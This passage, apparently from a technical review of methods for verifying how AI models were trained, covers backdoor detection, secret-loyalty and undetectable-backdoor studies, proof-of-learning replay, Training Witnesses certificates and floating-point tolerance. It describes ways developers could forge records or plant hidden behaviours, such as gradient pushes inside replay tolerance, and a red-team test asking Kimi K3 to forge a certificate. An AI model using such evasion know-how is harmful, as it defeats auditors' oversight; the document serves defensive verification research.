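A company that knows the method can try to defeat it. In the study's version of this attack, the company first trains a clean model, then continues training from those weights to add the backdoor, with a penalty for any change in the raw scores on normal pictures. Berta and colleagues mixed 15 models of this kind with 10 simpler poisoned ones and 25 clean ones. Even with a pool of 180 comparison models, normal test pictures gave a J of only 0.48, or 37 correct out of 50. Generated pictures gave the best result, a J of 0.72, or 43 correct.

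A program generates these pictures by searching for inputs that strongly activate a class in the model but look unlike normal members of that class. For the horse model, it produced pictures resembling fruit. The search needs access to the weights, so a customer who can only send queries can't run it. Berta and colleagues also concede that somebody may invent a better attack than theirs.

The pool and the adversarial training together take about a hundred times as much computation as training a single model. For the example run, ordinary training of 28 models would alone take 1.9 million GPU-hours. The authority can reuse its threshold on any number of companies as long as the task stays secret, which makes the method reasonable for small models and shared services. The method fails for a service that relies on the company's private data, because the authority can't train the comparison models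 without that data. It can also flag a company that only cut the training short, though a customer would presumably want to know that too.

Such clean results are unlikely for a language model, which has no short list of classes and can misbehave in far more ways. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a 2026 experiment in which Lamerton and Roger trained language models to favour a particular person or organisation under narrow conditions. Auditors who had a realistic level of access and saw only the models' answers could not tell them from unaltered models. Asking the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what they were looking for.

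*Planting Undetectable Backdoors* (2022) shows mathematically that a dishonest training service can keep hidden control over a model it has delivered. As Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains, the service can add a backdoor that is triggered only by a secret digital signature, and no test of inputs and outputs alone will find it. A verifier that finds no difference between the model and its comparison models therefore has some evidence against a large body of undeclared data, but very little against one carefully planted behaviour.

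### Marked examples

Customers of a training service often worry that the service did not use their data. It could save money by returning the original model or by training on only a small part of the data. In *vTune*, Zhang, Pal and colleagues offer a test for this that needs no comparison models. It works for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset.

Before sending the data, the customer copies about 0.5% of the examples and marks each copy with a trigger phrase at the end of the question and a signature phrase at the start of the answer. A language model writes both phrases to fit the subject of the dataset, and the signature must be too improbable to guess. After training, the customer sends some of the marked questions and counts how many answers start with the signature. About ten questions are enough. In the experiments, the service passed if at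 least 10% of the marked questions produced the signature.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three open models and seven datasets of 7,200 to 87,400 examples, including recipes, mathematics, medical questions and computer code. In the published results for two of the models, the signature appeared for at least 88% of the marked questions in most cases. The lowest rate, 36%, was for summaries of Japanese news articles, still far above the pass mark. Models without this training never produced the signature. Five marked examples were enough to teach it to a model, but two were not. The marking had little effect on how well the models did their intended tasks.

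The method also works when the weights are secret. Zhang and colleagues paid OpenAI to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and every marked question produced the signature. They concluded that OpenAI was providing the fine-tuning it sold.

The test's p-values, the probabilities that a cheating service would pass by guessing, range from about 10⁻⁴⁵ to 10⁻³³. The formula treats each match as a separate guess, but all the marked examples carry the same signature, so a service that guessed it once would match every time. The probability of a single correct guess is therefore the safer figure, and it is still negligible for a long, unusual phrase.

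Partial training is a more serious weakness. For a dataset of 10,000 examples, 50 of them marked, and a pass mark of half, Zhang and colleagues calculate that a service would have to train on 51% of the data to have an even chance of passing. At the 10% pass mark used in their experiments, a service that trained on a random tenth of the data would pass more than half the time. A stricter pass mark may not help much. The calculation assumes that the model produces the signature only for marked examples it trained on. But the marked examples all share one trigger, so a model that learned it from five of them might well produce the signature for the other 45.

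A service could also look for the marked examples and train only on those. GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, failed to find them in any of the full datasets. Counting repeated phrases worked better. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the recipes by their most frequent ten-word phrases, a marked example appeared after 0.5% of the dataset. They consider this attack unreliable because a cheating service doesn't know how long the phrases are. But it could try several lengths, so in a real dispute the customer should probably use many different triggers and signatures.

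A passed test shows that the service trained on some of the customer's data, but not how many times it went through the data or whether it adjusted all the weights or only a small added set, as in a cheaper method called LoRA. The test also can't detect undeclared data. A regulator could use marked examples only if it could add them before training started.

### Smaller comparison runs

A regulator checking a large pretraining run can save money by making its comparison runs smaller. A model with a tenth of the example run's weights, trained on a tenth of its tokens, takes 1% of the arithmetic, or about 670 GPU-hours. A pool of 28 such models would cost less than a third of one full run. The regulator then has to extrapolate from the small models to the full-size one.

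Developers do this routinely when they plan a large run. They train a series of small models and fit a curve such as

L = E + a · C⁻ᵇ,

where L is the loss, C is the computing power used, E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and a and b come from the fit. The verifier can use the same curve in reverse. It measures the loss of the developer's model and reads off how much computing power the reference algorithm would have needed to reach it.

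Reading the curve in reverse, to estimate computing power from loss, magnifies errors. If b = 0.15, for example, six times the computing power shrinks the removable part of the loss, a · C⁻ᵇ, by only 24%. A 5% error in the verifier's prediction of that part then puts its estimate of the computing power off by more than a third. An error of only 0.01 in b has nearly the same effect if the small runs were 1% of full size, and shifts the estimate by almost 60% if they were 0.1%. With errors this large, a verifier could still detect a sixfold difference in computing power, but could easily miss a run that was one and a half times as long as declared.

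Some information is lost entirely when the comparison model is small. A small model may do no better than guessing on a difficult exam, in which case its score can't be used to predict a large model's. If the small model trains on a random tenth of the documents, any book that occurs once in the data has a 90% chance of being left out. Smaller models also tend to memorise less of their training data. Small comparison runs are therefore better suited to questions about the amount of computing power than about particular works.

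### Checking a model with less data than it takes to train one

Theorists have asked whether a verifier could avoid the comparison run entirely. In 2021, Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification, in which a verifier tries to determine whether a rule that somebody else learned is nearly as accurate as the best rule of its kind. The verifier can draw a limited number of random examples and question the party that learned the rule, but does not trust the answers.

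An example in the 2023 conference version by Mutreja and Shafer can be restated in terms of a shop. The shop has room for 10,000 of 20,000 possible products and loses a sale whenever a customer asks for one it doesn't stock. To find a nearly optimal selection on its own, the shop would have to observe a number of purchases proportional to 10,000. With advice from a supplier it doesn't trust, it would need a number roughly proportional to 100, the square root of 10,000.

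The supplier sends a table of how often customers ask for each product. The shop checks the table against a few of its own sales and, if the table passes, uses it to work out the best selection. A few sales are enough because the shop can look at how often the same product sells more than once. If customers chose among 20,000 products with equal probability, the first repeat would typically come after fewer than 200 sales, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 often share a birthday. If the real demand differs much from the table, the pattern of repeats will usually differ too.

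Mutreja and Shafer (2026) prove a general limit on this saving in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*. They measure the complexity of a class of rules by its VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Learning a nearly optimal rule takes a number of examples proportional to d. Verifying that a rule is nearly optimal takes at least a number proportional to √d, even if the other party has unlimited computing power and knows everything about the population. If d is 1,000,000, learning takes about a million examples and verification at least about a thousand, ignoring constants and the required precision.

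Some classes reach this limit, such as the class of rules that output yes when a number falls within any of d intervals. For other classes, Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that verification takes nearly as many examples as learning, at least if the verifier accepts only rules from the class itself.

Mutreja and Shafer also extend the definition to allow a particular algorithm as the standard of comparison. The verifier then confirms that the developer's result is at most slightly worse than what that algorithm would achieve on average. This resembles the declared-data test without the comparison run, but it checks only that a model is good enough, which is what a customer wants to know. A regulator would also be suspicious of a model that is better than its declared training can explain. A model trained on pirated books passes PAC verification if it is accurate. The protocols also cover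 only simple rules and algorithms that work from averages over a population, which are very different from language model training.

### A secret algorithm on public data

The public-data test measures how good the developer's algorithm is without revealing how it works. It could go like this:

1. Before the real run, the developer publishes a hash of its training code and settings.
2. Later, the verifier chooses a public dataset and an amount of computing power.
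3. The developer brings the code to a facility that both sides accept. A program there confirms that its hash matches and trains a model from a new random start.
4. The verifier tests the resulting model. The code never leaves the facility.
5. The verifier trains the reference algorithm on the same public data and works out how much computing power it would need to match the developer's result.

The developer's gain is the computation the reference algorithm needs to get the same result, divided by the computation the secret algorithm used. A gain of two means the secret algorithm used half as much computation.

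The facility has to protect the developer's secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a monitored facility that confidential data never leave, even in encrypted form, and that discloses only what the parties agreed beforehand. According to an article in Lawfare, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have already tried part of this, demonstrating how several organisations could inspect a piece of code together and then run it on each other's private data. In the public-data test, the training code has to stay private, but both sides could inspect the program that tests the result.

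A developer that trained on undeclared data wants its algorithm to look as good as possible, because a large gain from the algorithm would explain why its model is better than expected. The test's assumptions have to hold even when the developer has this motive.

The code used in the facility must be the code from the real run. The hash alone can't establish this, because a developer could commit to its best algorithm and bring that to the facility, but train the real model with an ordinary algorithm plus undeclared data. To rule this out, the verifier needs evidence from the real run, such as checkpoints that the committed code can reproduce.

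The code must also not contain stored data or weights, and a limit on its size helps a lot to prevent this. The 8 billion weights of the example run take up 16 GB even as working copies, so a limit of 10 MB would keep out any model of similar size. But 10 MB can hold several million words of compressed text, enough for the answers to many well-known exams. The verifier should therefore write new test questions after the developer has handed over the code.

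Some honest training procedures use components that were themselves trained. A developer may use a small model to filter its data, or a large one to write synthetic examples. The large model would bring what it learned from its own training data into the facility. It is sensible to treat each trained component as an input with its own declaration, and to exclude any component without one from the public-data test.

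The hardest assumption to check is that the algorithm improves performance as much on the public data as on the private data. Suppose its main advantage is a filter that finds the best tenth of a messy collection of web pages. The measured gain would be too small on an already cleaned public dataset, because the filter would have little to remove, and too large on one messier than the developer's own. The verifier can use several public datasets that resemble the declared data in mixture and quality, and take the range of the results. It should also measure the gain at two or more model sizes, since an improvement that works on a small model may shrink or grow on a large one.

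### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. The developer of the example run declares 9.6 × 10²² operations. In the declared-data test, the verifier finds that the reference algorithm would have needed six times as many to match the developer's model. In the public-data test, the secret algorithm has a gain of two. The better algorithm explains a factor of two, which leaves

6 ÷ 2 = 3

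unexplained.

The developer may have used three times the declared computing power. The real run would then have taken 200,000 GPU-hours instead of 67,000. On a thousand GPUs, that is more than eight days instead of about three. The developer may instead have used undeclared data of unusually high quality, such as another company's model outputs, which can improve a model without a longer run. Or everything the developer declared may be true, and its algorithm may gain a factor of six on its own data but only two on the public data.

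Measurement error adds to the uncertainty. If the six could be anything from 4 to 9 and the two anything from 1.5 to 2.7, the unexplained factor is between 1.5 and 6.

How suspicious a factor of three is depends partly on how quickly algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The table shows what this rate implies for a verifier whose reference algorithm is older than the developer's.

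| Age of the reference algorithm compared with the developer's | Difference in computing power that normal progress would explain |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 6 times |
| 18 months | 15 times |
| 24 months | 36 times |

With only the declared-data test, the verifier could conclude nothing from the factor of six, because a reference algorithm one year out of date would produce the same result for an honest developer. Leading laboratories keep their best methods secret, so a reference algorithm built from published work will usually be behind. A regulator checking whether a run was twice as long as declared needs an even more current reference algorithm, since a factor of two corresponds to less than five months of algorithmic progress. If the verifier infers computing power from performance and underestimates the algorithm, it will overestimate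 the computing power.

The public-data test helps because it measures the developer's lead directly, but the remaining factor of three still equals only about seven months of average progress. A developer could have gained that much honestly by spending those months improving how it selects, cleans and orders its data, and little of that gain might show up on a public dataset. A remaining factor of thirty would be much harder to explain this way because it would equal almost two years of progress.

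The verifier can test the innocent explanation by asking the developer to bring a random tenth of the declared data into the facility along with the code. Using the secret algorithm to train a model with a tenth of the weights on this sample would take about 670 GPU-hours, and the verifier would again receive only the result. If the gain over the reference algorithm rises from two to about six, the data explain the difference. If it stays near two, the developer has to account for the rest, and the verifier has good reason to ask for the training record.

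## Replaying samples of the recorded training

A verifier with the training record can run the developer's algorithm instead of estimating how good it is. The verifier loads a checkpoint, runs the declared code on the declared batches up to the next checkpoint, and compares the result with the checkpoint the developer saved. Replaying one of the 500 intervals between checkpoints in the example run takes about 133 GPU-hours, and the verifier decides how many intervals to check.

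### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced this method in *Proof-of-Learning*, mainly to settle disputes over who owns a model. If someone steals a model, the thief and the owner both have the weights, but only the owner has the record of the training that produced them.

During training, the developer saves the weights every k steps. For every step it also saves the settings, a list of the examples in the batch and a hash of those examples. Afterwards it encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it. It also publishes a dated signature, so that nobody who copies the record later can claim to have had it first. The developer may hold back the data until the verifier asks for particular batches, and the hashes stop the developer from making up new ones.

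The verifier then does the following:

1. It checks the starting weights. They must either look like a random draw from a known distribution or belong to an earlier model that has a valid record of its own.
2. It measures how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints.
3. In each epoch (one pass through the data), it picks the Q intervals in which the weights moved furthest.
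4. It loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen interval and repeats the k steps.
5. It rejects the record if the distance between its own weights and the recorded ones is greater than a threshold δ.

A verifier needs the threshold because hardware noise makes every replay slightly different. Jia and colleagues measured this noise against the distance between two copies of a small image model trained from different random starts. Repeating single steps gave errors of about 0.1% of that distance. When they repeated the whole run of 78,000 steps from the same start, the error was about 96%, so the copy ended up almost as far from the original as a model trained from a different random start. A verifier therefore learns little from comparing the ends of two long runs and has to replay short stretches.

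Jia and colleagues chose to replay the steps that changed the weights most because a cheat can join the beginning of one run to the end of another. The only false step in such a record is the jump from the first run's weights to the second's. In their experiments, an epoch had 390 steps, so replaying one random step per epoch would have had about a 1 in 390 chance of finding the jump. Replaying the largest step in each epoch would always have found it, because the jump was much larger than any genuine step.

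The check on the starting weights was also sensitive. On average, at least one layer failed the test for randomness after seven training steps on one model and after one step on a larger model, when the models were still barely better than guessing.

If a model starts from an earlier one, the verifier has to accept both training records, so their probabilities of passing multiply. If each honest record passes 99% of the time, a model with four ancestors passes only about 95% of the time, because all five records have to pass.

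### What defenders changed

Later work produced false records that the original test accepted. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* that earlier schemes relied on intuition and experiments, so nobody knew which kinds of cheating those schemes ruled out.

Choi and colleagues tighten the rule for a training run's starting point. The original rule, which Chang and colleagues keep, accepts weights that look randomly drawn or a trained model with its own training record. Choi and colleagues instead compute the random starting weights from the data, which leaves the developer much less choice over them.

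Choi and colleagues also require developers to commit to the order of the training data before training starts, whereas the original scheme allowed developers to publish their record afterward.

The third change was to choose intervals at random. Jia and colleagues had already noticed that a developer who knows Q can use a very high learning rate to make Q large but genuine updates in every epoch, so that the verifier replays only those. They suggested replaying some random updates as well. More recent schemes rely on random selection and select intervals only after the developer has committed to its record. *OVIG* (2026) computes the selection from a hash that covers the committed final model and the saved states, so changing any of them would change the selection.

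A hash of the developer's own record isn't enough to select the intervals for replay, because the developer could make trivial changes to the record until the selection missed every false interval. With 5 false intervals among the 500 and 50 replays, this would take fewer than two attempts on average. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for customers who pay others to fine-tune their models, therefore requires independent randomness drawn only after the record is sealed.

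A verifier can combine the two methods by using 10 of its 50 replays on the intervals with the largest movements and 40 on random intervals. Its chance of catching any of 5 false intervals that don't stand out then falls from 41% to 35%, but this seems worthwhile because the verifier is almost certain to check a conspicuous jump.

### How many intervals to replay

Suppose a record has n intervals, k of them are false, and the verifier replays s different intervals chosen at random. There are C(n, s) ways to choose s intervals out of n, and C(n − k, s) of them contain no false interval. If a replay always exposes a false interval, the chance of catching the developer is

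P = 1 − C(n − k, s) / C(n, s).

For the example run, n is 500.

| False intervals | Intervals replayed | GPU-hours | Chance of catching the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28 | 3,700 | 95% |
| 5 | 50 | 6,700 | 41% |
| 5 | 225 | 30,000 | 95% |
| 1 | 50 | 6,700 | 10% |
| 1 | 475 | 63,300 | 95% |

At $2 per GPU-hour, 50 replays cost about $13,000 and 225 cost about $60,000. Each replay starts from its own checkpoint, so a verifier with enough machines can run them all at once.

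A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − k/n)ˢ, is a common approximation. *Learning-Driven Adaptive Audit Scheduling* (2026), which covers checks on stored files, gives both formulas. The approximation works well for small samples. For 5 false intervals and 50 replays, it gives 39% instead of 41%. For 225 replays, it gives 90% instead of 95%, because it assumes the verifier can pick the same interval more than once.

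Five intervals contain 20 billion tokens, the amount of pirated text in the earlier example. If the developer mixed the pirated books evenly into the whole run, the records of all 500 intervals would be false, and a single replay would expose this. A developer that expects replays will therefore put its undeclared data into as few intervals as possible. But adding a lot of data to one interval makes the weights move suspiciously far.

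A 41% chance of being caught would probably deter a company that stands to lose its licence or its customers. The table is discouraging for treaty partners, since catching a single false interval with 95% confidence takes almost as much computation as repeating the whole run.

Replay also reveals a lot of training data and many checkpoints to the verifier. The example run uses its data once, so replaying 50 intervals reveals a tenth of the dataset, or 200 billion tokens, and up to 100 checkpoints. Replaying 225 intervals reveals almost half the dataset. The replays should therefore take place on machines that neither side can copy from.

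The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce the run. If the developer's machines are too unusual or expensive for the verifier to match, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could repeat a chosen interval itself and save checkpoints more often, so that the verifier would replay only parts of that interval. The developer could still hide the whole discrepancy in one short part, so the verifier would again have to choose the parts carefully.

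### Shorter intervals

The chance of catching a cheat depends mainly on the fraction of intervals that are false and the number of intervals replayed, and barely on their length. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives an example in which 100 of a computation's 1,000 blocks are false, and checking 10 blocks exposes the fraud about 65% of the time. A verifier can therefore save a lot of computing by replaying many short intervals instead of a few long ones.

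The table shows this for the example run, assuming the same 5,000 consecutive steps are false and the verifier wants a 95% chance of detecting them.

| Developer saves a checkpoint every | Intervals | False intervals | Replays needed | GPU-hours | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 500 | 5 | 225 | 30,000 | 56 TB |
| 100 steps | 5,000 | 50 | 290 | 3,900 | 560 TB |
| 1 step | 500,000 | 5,000 | 298 | 40 | 56,000 TB |

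With a checkpoint at every step, the verifier would need only 40 GPU-hours, but the developer would have to store 56 petabytes. Jia and colleagues halve the storage by saving the weights at lower precision, but that is still far too much to be practical. The developer needs a way to fix the model's state at every step without storing all of it.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's system, Training Witnesses, takes a short fingerprint of the weights at every step and replays a small random sample of steps during training, on the developer's own machines. The developer doesn't have to store the old state because it is still available when the step is replayed. The system produces a certificate that outsiders can check without repeating any training.

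A protected program runs next to the training code and writes the certificate. At each step:

1. The program records fingerprints of the current weights, the optimizer's state and the batch.
2. The developer's code performs the training step.
3. The program records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
4. It hashes these fingerprints together with the previous record and a number unique to the run, and turns the result into a random number between 0 and 1.
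5. If that number is below a fixed limit, 0.01 in the tests, the program restores the old state and repeats the step with the declared code. It compares the fingerprint of the weights, the complete optimizer state and one weight chosen at random.
6. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous record, and replaces the signing key with a new one.

The developer must commit to the result of each step before it can know whether the program will replay that step. The hashes link the records into a chain, so the developer can't remove or change a record without breaking the links after it. Someone who verifies the certificate checks the signatures, links and replay results, and confirms that each step began where the previous one ended. They also compute the finished model's fingerprint and look for it in the chain.

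To fingerprint the weights, the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the results. For example, with a row of three weights, a, b and c, and the single direction (2, 3, 6), the program calculates 2a + 3b + 6c. Changing only one weight always changes this sum, but a cheat could raise a by 3 and lower b by 2 without changing it. With 41 random directions, a cheat has to change at least 42 weights in the same row to leave all 41 sums the same. The calculation is fast enough to do at every training step.

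The batches get two hashes. One is an ordinary secure hash that ties the batch to the chain. The other covers every overlapping run of L tokens, where L is the shortest passage that the system treats as a sample. It treats the token numbers t₁ to t_L as the digits of a large number and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime p:

h = (t₁ · aᴸ⁻¹ + t₂ · aᴸ⁻² + … + t_L) mod p,

where a is a fixed base. A verifier who wants to know whether a document was in the training data computes the same hashes for the document and searches for them in the certificate. If none of them appear, none of the document's passages of L tokens were in the recorded batches. A paraphrase or translation would give different hashes, so the absence of a book's exact words doesn't rule out a rewritten version.

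The example run would produce about 2 trillion of these passage hashes, or 16 TB at 8 bytes each. A verifier can process them as they arrive without storing them all. But publishing them would let a competitor test whether any text it can guess was in the data, so the developer may prefer to have a trusted party answer queries instead.

#### What the tests found

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On their largest model, which they trained on two GPUs, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. In a short test on a small model, the training loss was exactly the same with and without the system.

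They also replaced, added and removed training sequences. With 1% of the steps replayed, the system almost always detected these changes at levels where data poisoning had worked in earlier research. The test by Choi and colleagues, which looks for traces of declared data, was much worse at detecting additions.

In these tests, the false data were spread evenly over the run. If each step has a 1% chance of being replayed and a replay always exposes a false step, a record with k false steps passes with probability 0.99ᵏ. A developer with 300 false steps, which contain only 0.06% of the data in the example run, would be caught about 95% of the time. A developer with a single false step would be caught 1% of the time, and that step's batch of 4 million tokens could hold thousands of harmful documents. But one step changes the weights only a little, so the developer would probably need more than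 one to teach the model something lasting.

If the same overhead applied to the example run, the certificate would add up to 12,700 GPU-hours, or about $25,000. Repeating the steps would take only 670 of those hours. The certificate would cost less than half as much as replaying 225 ordinary intervals, and it detects much smaller frauds. However, the developer pays for it on every run, while a regulator could replay intervals only for the runs it doubts. The example model is also four times as large as any in the tests and would train on far more GPUs, so the real overhead could differ.

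#### What the certificate assumes

The system runs on the developer's machines, so its security depends on the program that writes the certificate. In the version that Liu and Sharma measured, white-box cryptography disguises the program's secret keys so that someone who has the program can't easily extract them. The system assumes that the developer cannot change the program, copy its secret parts or imitate its behaviour. A developer that could do any of these could sign a false history.

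To test the protection, Liu and Sharma gave the software to Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a valid certificate for a model with undeclared training data. K3 failed after eight hours. Liu and Sharma acknowledge that this was a minimal test and that the system has had no full professional audit. A company or state with a strong reason to cheat could spend months on the problem. The protected program also shares a Python process with the developer's code, and they describe their safeguards against interference within that process as best-effort.

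Their mathematical proofs assume the system uses a zkVM, a virtual machine that produces a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. This is safer and would remove the need to hide keys from the developer. They introduced the white-box version because it is faster, so neither version has both the low overheads and the stronger security.

The proofs also give a much weaker guarantee against changes designed to preserve the fingerprint. A replay compares the optimizer's full state, which training on undeclared data normally changes too. But if someone changes only 42 of the example model's 8 billion weights and leaves the fingerprint and the optimizer's state intact, a replay that checks one random weight has about a 1 in 190 million chance of finding the change. Liu and Sharma tried to exploit this weakness by changing a 100-million-parameter model's answers while preserving its fingerprint.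 The fingerprint still exposed every altered model they report, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out a better attack.

The verifier must also have the complete starting weights and optimizer state, because the certificate doesn't cover how they were produced. It must also count an abandoned run as a failure. Otherwise, a developer could repeat a run until no replay hit a false step. Liu and Sharma estimate that this would take about 100 full runs, but the number depends on how many steps the developer falsifies. A record with 100 false steps would pass 37% of the time, so three attempts would usually be enough.

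### Someone still has to read the program

Replay shows that the declared program turns one checkpoint into the next, but not that the model learns from the data. A developer that wants credit for safety training without making its model more cautious could write a program that multiplies the loss by zero for every safety document. The documents would appear in the batches with the right hashes, and every replay would match, but the model would learn nothing from them. A program could also move the weights towards a target stored in its own code, regardless of what the batches contain.

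Jia and colleagues avoid this by accepting only algorithms that are on a known list or have their own proof. That works for standard methods, but the leading laboratories change their algorithms often and keep the changes secret. Liu and Sharma limit the size of the program so that it can't contain a large amount of data or a finished model. A size limit wouldn't stop the program that ignores safety documents, since ignoring them takes only one extra line. Liu and Sharma's system can also keep the program secret and show the verifier only its hash. In that case, someone the verifier trusts has to read the code under a confidentiality agreement.

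Whoever reads the training program should find out where it gets every number that affects the weights, and which parts of the batch count towards the loss. It also helps to run the same step on a different batch. If the weights change in almost the same way, the data probably has little effect on what the model learns.

Chang and colleagues consider the case in which the verifier receives only an executable file and can't tell what happens inside it. They reason that honest training leaves more information about the data in the checkpoints than a forged record does. Their verifier tries to recover some of that information:

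1. It takes a stretch of the recorded checkpoints and generates a small set of artificial pictures.
2. It adjusts the pictures until training on them with the submitted program moves the weights along nearly the same path.
3. It trains new models on these pictures and tests them on real ones.
4. It repeats this for every party that claims the model and accepts the record whose pictures produce the most accurate models.

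The experiments covered three kinds of image model and two collections of photographs, with seven forged records in each case. With the largest sets of artificial pictures, models from the honest record were always more accurate than those from the forgeries. The margin was sometimes small, and in the closest case they were only 1.07 times as accurate as models from the best forgery. With smaller sets, models from a forged record were often the most accurate.

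The method suits an ownership dispute, where one of the claimants probably has the real record. A regulator usually has only one record and nothing to compare it with. Chang and colleagues leave the method's use on large language models as an open problem, because most methods for generating such data work on images and the computation grows with the number of weights. A regulator that can demand the source code is better off reading it.

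### Replaying reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers during the run, and the training code uses them and their scores to update the weights. If the verifier repeats only the update, it confirms that the recorded answers lead to the recorded weights, but not that the model being trained generated those answers. A developer could take answers from another company's model, record them as its own model's, and pass every replay of the update. The verifier therefore has to repeat the generation and scoring too.

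To reproduce the answers a model generated during training, a verifier needs the exact weights that produced each answer, the prompts, the random seed, the settings for choosing tokens, and the software that ran the model. Large systems often keep generating answers while the weights are being updated, so answers in the same batch may come from slightly different versions of the model, and the record has to identify the version used for each one. Rounding causes more trouble here than in pretraining, because a tiny difference can change one token, which may change everything the model generates after it.

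Regenerating the model's answers also takes a lot of GPU time. Suppose each reinforcement learning step for the example model uses 8 million tokens of answers. Repeating the update takes about 16 minutes on one GPU. Generating the answers takes only a third as much arithmetic, but the model has to produce each answer one token at a time, which uses the chip inefficiently. If the chip runs at a tenth of its usual speed, generating the answers takes another 53 minutes.

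A faster check is to give the recorded answers to the recorded model and calculate the probability it assigns to each token. The model can process all the tokens of an answer at once, so this takes only about five minutes. Answers copied from a different model would usually contain too many tokens with a low probability. But the developer could generate a hundred answers to each prompt with the recorded model and record only the eight that suit the developer. All eight would pass, because the model did generate them. To catch this, the verifier has to fix the seed for every answer in advance and regenerate at least a sample of the answers.

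Replay is also harder when a model searches the web or runs programs during training. The model learns partly from what these tools return, and the same search may give different results a month later. The developer can record the results so that the verifier can check what the model did with them. The verifier would still need separate evidence, such as a signed log from the search service, to confirm that the results were genuine.

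Replaying samples of the training is easier when the system is open. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a decentralised reinforcement learning system with public code, a public training loop and its own verification pipeline. A private laboratory would have to give a verifier the same materials in confidence. *Training Witnesses* doesn't yet remove that need, because its certificate covers the update and its input batch but doesn't show that the model wrote the answers in that batch.

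## Telling rounding differences from cheating

Because of rounding, a replay rarely reproduces the recorded weights exactly, even if the developer was honest. The verifier needs a way to tell these harmless differences from the effects of undeclared data or a changed algorithm.

### Why the same training gives different weights

Most of the arithmetic in training uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it works from left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 still gives 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

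Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* gives the example of adding 10.02, 0.2 and a number close to 13.1628. In the common 32-bit format, adding them in two different orders gives sums that differ by about two millionths. If the program then rounds both sums to a 16-bit format, one becomes 23.375 and the other about 23.391, because one sum was exactly halfway between these values and the other was just above. Rounding to 16 bits makes the difference about 8,000 times larger.

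Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum, often of thousands of terms, and a GPU splits this sum among many small processors. Chips with different numbers of processors split it differently, which changes the order in which the terms are added. The order also depends on the kernel, the program that performs one operation on the GPU. Software often tests the speed of several kernels and picks the fastest, and each may add in a different order. Some kernels multiply and add in one instruction that rounds once, while others round after each step. The cluster's layout matters too, because the number of partial sums depends on how many GPUs share the sum.

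In the newest low-precision formats, even a fixed order doesn't make results match across manufacturers, because their chips round intermediate results differently. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in a 4-bit format on AMD and NVIDIA chips, with the same starting weights and batches. With standard software, the losses on the two chips differed from the first step onward. The median difference was 0.75% on web text, and the largest was 13%. *Hawkeye* (2026) reports that NVIDIA leaves many details of its matrix units unspecified, including how they round.

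### The trouble with a tolerance

If the tolerance in a replay check is too narrow, the verifier will reject honest developers. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which checks a GPU's gradients by recalculating them on a protected processor, notes that requiring exact agreement would abort every honest run. Even if only 1% of honest intervals fall outside the tolerance, a verifier who replays 50 honest intervals has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

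A wide tolerance leaves room for manipulation. *OVIG* describes an attack in which the developer adds a small multiple of a second gradient to the genuine one at each step. The second gradient pushes the model towards a wrong answer the developer has chosen. The developer makes this push as strong as the tolerance allows.

The attack became easier as the replayed intervals got longer, because differences between honest runs grow during an interval and the verifier has to tolerate them. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, the verifier limited the distance between the reported and replayed weights. The attack changed none of 100 selected answers with single-step intervals, 13 with 100-step intervals and all 100 with 2,000-step intervals. General performance tests would probably miss such changes. In a separate experiment, an attack changed all 10 chosen answers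 while the model's overall accuracy moved by only 0.02 percentage points.

Small deviations can also accumulate. Each replay starts from the developer's own checkpoint, so a developer could deviate by the full tolerance in each of the example run's 500 intervals. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* proposes capping the running total of deviations found in randomly checked steps, which limits how far the developer can alter the run as a whole.

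### Logging the rounding

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh) avoids the need for a tolerance by using the rounding log mentioned earlier. The trainer and the auditor both compute in a more precise format than the model needs, such as 64-bit instead of 32-bit, and round to 32 bits after each layer. Their 64-bit results differ only in the last digits, so rounding usually removes the difference.

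Rounding fails to remove the small difference between two chips' results when a result lies close to the point where rounding changes direction. Suppose both sides round to whole numbers, and the trainer's chip gives 2.5001 where the auditor's gives 2.4999. The trainer gets 3 and the auditor gets 2. To avoid this mismatch, the trainer logs that it rounded up, and the auditor follows the log.

However, the auditor can't always copy the trainer's rounding direction. If the trainer rounds 3.0001 down to 3, an auditor who computed 2.9999 and also rounds down will get 2. The trainer therefore marks results this close to a rounded value as "ignore", and the auditor rounds them normally.

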